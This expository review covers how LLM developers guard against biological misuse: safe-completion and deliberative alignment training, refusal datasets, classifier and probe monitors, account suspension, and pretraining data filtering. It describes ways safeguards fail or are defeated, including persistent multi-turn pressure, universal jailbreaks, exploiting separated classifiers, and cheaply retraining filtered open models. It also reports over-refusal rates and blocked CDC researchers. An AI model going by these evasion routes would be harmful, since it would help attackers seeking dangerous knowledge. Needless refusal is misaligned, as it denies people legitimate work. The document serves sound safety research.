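*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how training a model to either comply or refuse can fail. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question whose answer could have had a dangerous use, then refused a more suspicious-sounding request for exactly the same information.

Safe-completion training scores the content of the answer:

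reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that follows OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a minor one. Helpfulness includes offering safe alternatives or explaining a refusal clearly. Suppose a detailed hazardous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.2 and 1, and a general explanation with safe alternatives scores 0.7 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.7, so the model learns to give the general explanation.

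Multiplying the scores addresses the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described, since no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. Some conflict remains, because a fully helpful answer with a minor violation, scoring 0.8 for safety, would earn 0.8 and beat the general explanation. The method therefore depends on the grader rating the severity of violations accurately.

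Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with one trained to refuse, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The models differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, about equally safe on openly malicious ones, and more helpful on both. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the two models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

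GPT-5's reasoning model did better than o3 on the biology prompts in both respects. Its failures were also milder. 14.7% of its unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This matters for synthesis instructions because an unsafe answer without the key details is much less useful to an attacker. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training.

Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automated graders. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

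None of these tests included a user who kept pressing. If partial concessions make further compliance more likely, as the mixture model predicts, the method could improve the first answer but leave later ones vulnerable.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on multi-turn conversations modelled on real use. The reasoning model generally matched or beat o3. The fast model improved on GPT-4o for requests about illegal activity, which OpenAI credits to safe-completions, but did worse in several other areas. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, cutting the fast model's score on a sycophancy test from 0.145 to 0.052. That training could have helped under social pressure, as the countermeasure to sycophancy training did in the Qwen models, so the results can't separate its effect from that of safe-completions.

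### Reasoning about written rules

Safe-completion training builds on the method in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which teaches models the text of human-written safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering. Developers first give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant rules, and record its reasoning and answer. They use another model to discard bad examples. Then they remove the rules from the requests and train the model on the remaining examples, so it has to recall the rules. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning.

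The first reported results were good. The Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3* repeats OpenAI's main finding that its o1 models balanced refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o did. The o1 models were also better at reasoning in general, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the written rules.

Training a model to reason about rules doesn't erase its earlier behavior. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used larger reasoning models to teach six small open models to reason this way. When a trained model gave an unsafe answer, it often answered the same request safely in more than half of eight attempts. The internal activations for its unsafe answers were also closer to the original model's than those for its safe answers were.

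The researchers used this difference to choose, from each set of eight answers, the one that least resembled the original model's behaviour. On three test sets, this reduced attack success rates by an average of 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4%. The gains persisted after reinforcement learning. The method also reduced performance by 7.6% on mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge.

These results fit the theory that training makes old behaviour less likely without removing it. They also mean that asking again could still get an unsafe answer, because the same model gives both safe and unsafe answers to the same request. But the student models were small, at most 14 billion parameters, and learned from other models' reasoning. OpenAI can train much larger models for longer, so old behaviour may return less often in those models.

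Turning on reasoning also roughly halved the success of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, but that comparison doesn't show which part of the reasoning helped. Ma and colleagues tested this in Llama by removing one step of their method at a time. Without the explicit decision, the model became less safe than the original on human-written attacks, even though it still assessed the user's intent before replying. Removing the assessment but keeping the decision reduced safety much less.

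Assessing harm therefore helped little unless the model also had to act on its assessment. This matches the measurements inside models, which showed that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. The assessment in this experiment was only one line long, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length and reach a decision as they do so.

### The refusal and the reasons for it

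In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked which part of a sample refusal teaches a model to be safe. A typical sample begins with a stock statement of refusal and then gives the reasons. They trained four base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions, keeping the statement, the reasons or both in the sample refusals.

Removing the stock opening from the training refusals did not make the models much easier to jailbreak, although shallow alignment might suggest that it would. On four sets of jailbreak tests, Llama 3.1 8B complied with an average of 20% of requests when trained on reasons alone and 21% when trained on both the opening and the reasons. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 15% and 16%. Training on the opening alone gave the worst results, 25% for Llama and 27% for Mistral.

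The statement did have a large effect on over-refusal. When Llama's training examples included both the statement and the reasons, it answered only 39% and 41% of the requests in two sets of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. With reasons alone, it answered 71% and 60%. With reasons that named the specific problem with a request, it answered 80% and 72%. Kim and Kim conclude that stock phrases encourage models to refuse based on alarming words instead of the request's meaning.

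When the researchers removed the statement, compliance with one set of plainly harmful requests rose slightly, from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral. For weapon instructions, a developer might reasonably accept more over-refusal to avoid that increase.

The result narrows the shallow-alignment explanation without disproving it. An answer that opens by explaining why an act is dangerous still starts in a safe direction, so the opening can matter even if the stock phrase doesn't. Ma and colleagues' models depended heavily on an explicit decision, but their training included decisions to comply as well as to refuse, which may explain the apparent conflict with this result. When Ma and colleagues removed the assessment, over-refusal rose, which agrees with Kim and Kim's finding that reasons help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

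Reasoning models don't reliably avoid over-refusal either. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 29 models about 1,100 harmless requests that looked dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of them, while two other reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, complied with far fewer. Training on answers that separated the safe and unsafe meanings of a request reduced needless refusals, and the researchers report no loss of overall safety.

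### Longer conversations and attackers who adapt

Ma and colleagues trained on at most seven turns, whereas Salmani and Lewis followed conversations through 51 answers and saw safety continue to decline. If unfamiliar length is part of the problem, a model trained on seven turns could have the same problem in longer conversations. The training would have to generalize far beyond seven turns to protect against a user who sends fifty messages.

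Rewarding only the final turn may also limit what the models learned. It suits conversations that begin innocently and become harmful at the end. When Ma and colleagues spread the reward over every turn, the model complied more readily and became less safe, probably because most of the earlier turns were easy. But a user who repeats a plain request for weapon instructions makes a harmful request at every turn. Young left open how best to divide the reward among turns, and the answer may depend on the kind of pressure.

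Their training did greatly reduce the risk that a repeated request succeeds by luck. Across 1,248 answers to direct harmful requests, sampled with varied settings, each trained model decided to comply at most 0.2% of the time. At a rate of 0.2%, a user would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such decision in fifty independent attempts. A developer would therefore need a much larger sample to rule out a danger from repeated requests.

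Ma and colleagues tested only scripted attacks, so if the model refused at the third turn, the next message was the same as if it had complied. A real user could respond to the refusal, offer a new justification or follow up on a partial answer. After a refusal, the rest of the script might have been less effective than a live attacker would be. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt remain an open problem.

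Lyu and colleagues did include two attacks in which another model writes or refines the requests. Their training reduced successes from 15 to 2 out of 200 for one and from 11 to 2 for the other. The success rate of a third attack, an automated search for effective wording, fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. Here they compared the repaired model only with the original, so ordinary refusal training might have produced some of the gain. In Qi and colleagues' earlier experiment, the same kind of search still succeeded 18% to 19% of the time after the repair, more often than any other attack they compared.

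Refining a request over many attempts doesn't test what happens as refusals and concessions build up in one conversation, though it resembles persistence. OpenAI's multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra used adaptive attackers, but the tests compared complete models, so they can't show which change in training caused the difference between the models.

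## Safeguards outside the model and what they cost

Better training makes a model less likely to give way, but it can still fail, and a user can keep trying. OpenAI designed GPT-5's protections on the assumption that people seeking a biological weapon would mainly rely on "persistent probing". Before the release, testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety wrote prompts meant to draw out dangerous information, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of a challenging set of them. OpenAI therefore also screens conversations with separate models and suspends accounts, as does Anthropic. Some developers also remove hazardous material from the training data.

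### Two layers that may fail together

Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of hazardous requests, and a separate filter misses 5% of them. If the two failures are independent, both fail on 0.5% of requests. But if every request that gets past the filter also gets past the model, both fail on 5%, and the model's refusals add nothing to the filter's protection. A developer who tests the model and the filter separately can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

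The difference between a 0.5% and a 5% success rate per attempt matters more when a user persists. Over fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 22% at the lower rate and about 92% at the higher one.

Two safeguards are more likely to fail together if they share a weakness, for example because developers trained both on the same kinds of attack. For this reason, OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's refusals separately from its biological classifiers.

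### How a safeguard classifier learns what to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first system of this kind. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but prohibits helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. They then had a language model with no refusal training write sample requests and answers for each category.

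The researchers varied these samples by translating and rewording them and by adding known jailbreaks. They also used a model to generate new attacks, including some that ran over several turns. They included harmless examples so that the classifiers would learn what not to flag. If a new threat appears, developers can change the written rules and generate new training data without retraining the chatbot.

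One classifier checked the user's input. Another checked the chatbot's answer as it appeared, estimating after each token how likely the full answer was to be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. This compensates for shallow alignment because the second classifier checks the whole answer, including the words after its opening.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, although some people extracted harmful information. The prototype resisted the attacks partly by refusing far more often than a commercial product could.

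The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. According to Anthropic, the attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers also refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and raised computing costs by 23.7%. This low refusal rate was not measured on the version that went through 3,000 hours of human testing. Anthropic acknowledges that a participant in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against this first generation of classifiers.

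### Reading the whole conversation

A message that is harmless by itself can be dangerous in context. If a user asks only which step went wrong, a filter that checks one message at a time will find nothing to block, even if the previous ten messages were about making a toxin. Such a filter could also have missed much of the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured, because their simulated user's messages tended to look safer over time.

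An answer can also look harmless to a reader who hasn't seen the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested Anthropic's earlier design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found attacks that exploited the separation between its two classifiers. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

This made screening take 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to use the full classifier less often. In the next version, a classifier that needed less compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a stronger one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini (2026)* traces this arrangement to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a quick first check discarded most of the material.

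In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's own internal activations. The chatbot computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system then combines their scores.

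A probe can act directly on a model's internal signal of harm, even when the model would answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and the classifier therefore shared fewer errors, and combining them gave better protection than either alone.

The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight weapons-related questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

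| Design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

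Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design. The one serious vulnerability they found took 30 hours, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to computing costs, so expense is no longer much of a reason to leave such a system out.

The evidence for better protection is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. At the old design's rate, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also contrasts the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in 2025. But a later version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement didn't come from reading the whole exchange or from the probe.

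None of these figures shows whether the classifiers stay reliable over fifty messages. Reading the whole conversation may help a classifier only if it was also trained on long conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained classifiers on single exchanges, and these tended to miss more of a harmful answer when a longer conversation came before it.

### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI used a two-stage safeguard for GPT-5's reasoning models. A fast classifier identified conversations about biology. A reasoning model then compared their content with a list of biological threats and determined whether the user could see it. The system checked user messages, information from outside tools and the final answer at each turn.

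In OpenAI's tests, the first stage caught 96.0% of biology-related conversations. On a deliberately difficult set, the second stage caught 83.8% of dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI accepted the false flags because it considered a missed danger worse than a blocked legitimate answer.

The second stage missed 16.2% of the dangerous content in that test, and GPT-5 itself failed on 7.9% of the PhD testers' prompts. If those rates applied to the same requests and the failures were independent, both would fail on about 1.3% of requests. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, both would fail on 7.9%. The rates come from different test sets, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much the overlap matters.

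With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI introduced a set of classifiers that read the model's activations, and it kept them for GPT-6 Astra. If they detect a likely harmful answer in certain higher-risk uses, the system pauses the answer while a second model checks it. These checks also block some help that the model's training would allow, such as troubleshooting experiments with respiratory viruses.

### Safeguards that testers have defeated

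Expert testers have defeated several of these layered systems. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer protecting GPT-5. Its testers had non-public information about the safeguards. OpenAI said it was fixing the weakness, and that anyone developing such an attack on the public service would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account.

Anthropic's two-stage classifiers withstood its bounty programme, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These results fit the institute's finding that the time needed to attack biological safeguards had risen from minutes to hours. Safeguards outside the model make successful attacks slower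 and rarer, but skilled attackers can still succeed.

### Suspending accounts and informing the authorities

Suspending a user's account limits how many times they can try, whereas a refusal stops only one answer. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a user who loses access after ten attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 22% after fifty. In one public test of GPT-5, OpenAI's safeguards blocked attackers about once every four messages, so a persistent attacker would quickly build up a record of blocked messages.

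OpenAI uses automated systems and human experts to review suspicious conversations. It bans people who try to create a biological threat and tries to stop them from returning under new accounts. In extreme cases it may inform law enforcement, though it didn't do so in the cases the Wall Street Journal reported.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can take smaller steps first, such as monitoring an account more closely, restricting what the account can do, or asking the user to apply for special access. It also trained the model to follow a stricter policy on biology when a situation appears risky.

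Enforcement is harder when another business builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model, because OpenAI may be able to see only the business and not its customers. OpenAI therefore asks developers to attach an identifier to each user's messages. If a developer doesn't, OpenAI may withdraw its access after repeated dangerous requests.

A suspension can also affect someone with legitimate aims. Tom's Guide reports in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that the company acted on the researchers' evasive behaviour without knowing whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen.

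### Models that anyone can download

According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* summary, refusal training and input filters are plausible protections only when users access a model through an interface its developer monitors. Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no account, can leave out the classifiers and can retrain the model to stop refusing, often cheaply.

Data filtering offers some protection even after someone downloads the model. Developers remove hazardous texts from the pretraining data, so the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal under pressure. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers used a classifier to find information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. The models kept their useful abilities,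 but their margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge shrank by 33%. On a test where guessing scores 25%, for example, that would be a fall from 55% to 45%.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025, tested whether this protection would survive further training. Restoring the lost knowledge in a model with 6.9 billion parameters took up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps can undo safeguards that developers add after the initial training. Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute made a stronger claim in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

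That now looks too strong. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost less than $100 in computing. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published an experiment on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences instead of text. These models don't converse or refuse, but scientists can use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on a full collection of proteins and some without viral proteins.

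Filtering worked selectively, and its effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved only 36% as much with filtering as without it. For other proteins, the figure was 99%. However, much of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and filtering had little or no clear effect for several other families.

When the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing data, performance on viral proteins recovered almost completely. For the largest model, the computing cost was $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be harder to reverse in much larger models, but the researchers didn't test any. Their estimates leave out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public, but hazardous knowledge in other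 fields may be harder to collect.

Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the models predicted protein properties, and they caution that this doesn't show how much harm the models could enable. A filtered chatbot may lack hazardous knowledge but still be able to use it if a user supplies it in a document, or perhaps if the chatbot can search the web.

### The cost to legitimate research

The latest classifiers require little extra computation, so their main drawback is now the legitimate requests they block. A refusal rate of 0.05% means that the system refuses one request in 2,000, including some that are dangerous. But the mistaken refusals won't affect all users equally. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all the mistaken refusals were among them, an overall rate of 0.05% could mean that the system refused up to 5% of biology requests.

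The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. The article doesn't specify which safeguard was responsible or whether the refusal delayed the outbreak response. Still, a public health agency may need details during an outbreak that these systems withhold from the public.

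According to Ynet, Alexandra Sanderford, one of Anthropic's safety leaders, defended this balance by saying that the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution".

Results for GPT-6 Astra show the same trade-off. In SecureBio's test with safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%.

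A system can also offer weaker help instead of refusing. When a biology request triggers the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the system redirects the user to a less powerful model and displays a notice (Fortune, 2026). The user therefore knows about the restriction and can look for help elsewhere.

OpenAI's main response is to give some researchers more access than the public gets. Its Trusted Access for Biology Research programme lets approved organisations get detailed answers that could be used for good or harm. OpenAI checks each organisation and its intended work, monitors its use, and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

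This approach relies on evidence that a conversation can't provide, since anyone can claim to be a virologist. But because the programme approves organisations, an independent scientist may not qualify, and a laboratory that faces a sudden outbreak may not have approval in time. The programme also creates a new weak point, because the safety of the whole system depends partly on the security of the organisations it admits, as OpenAI acknowledged when it planned the programme for GPT-5.
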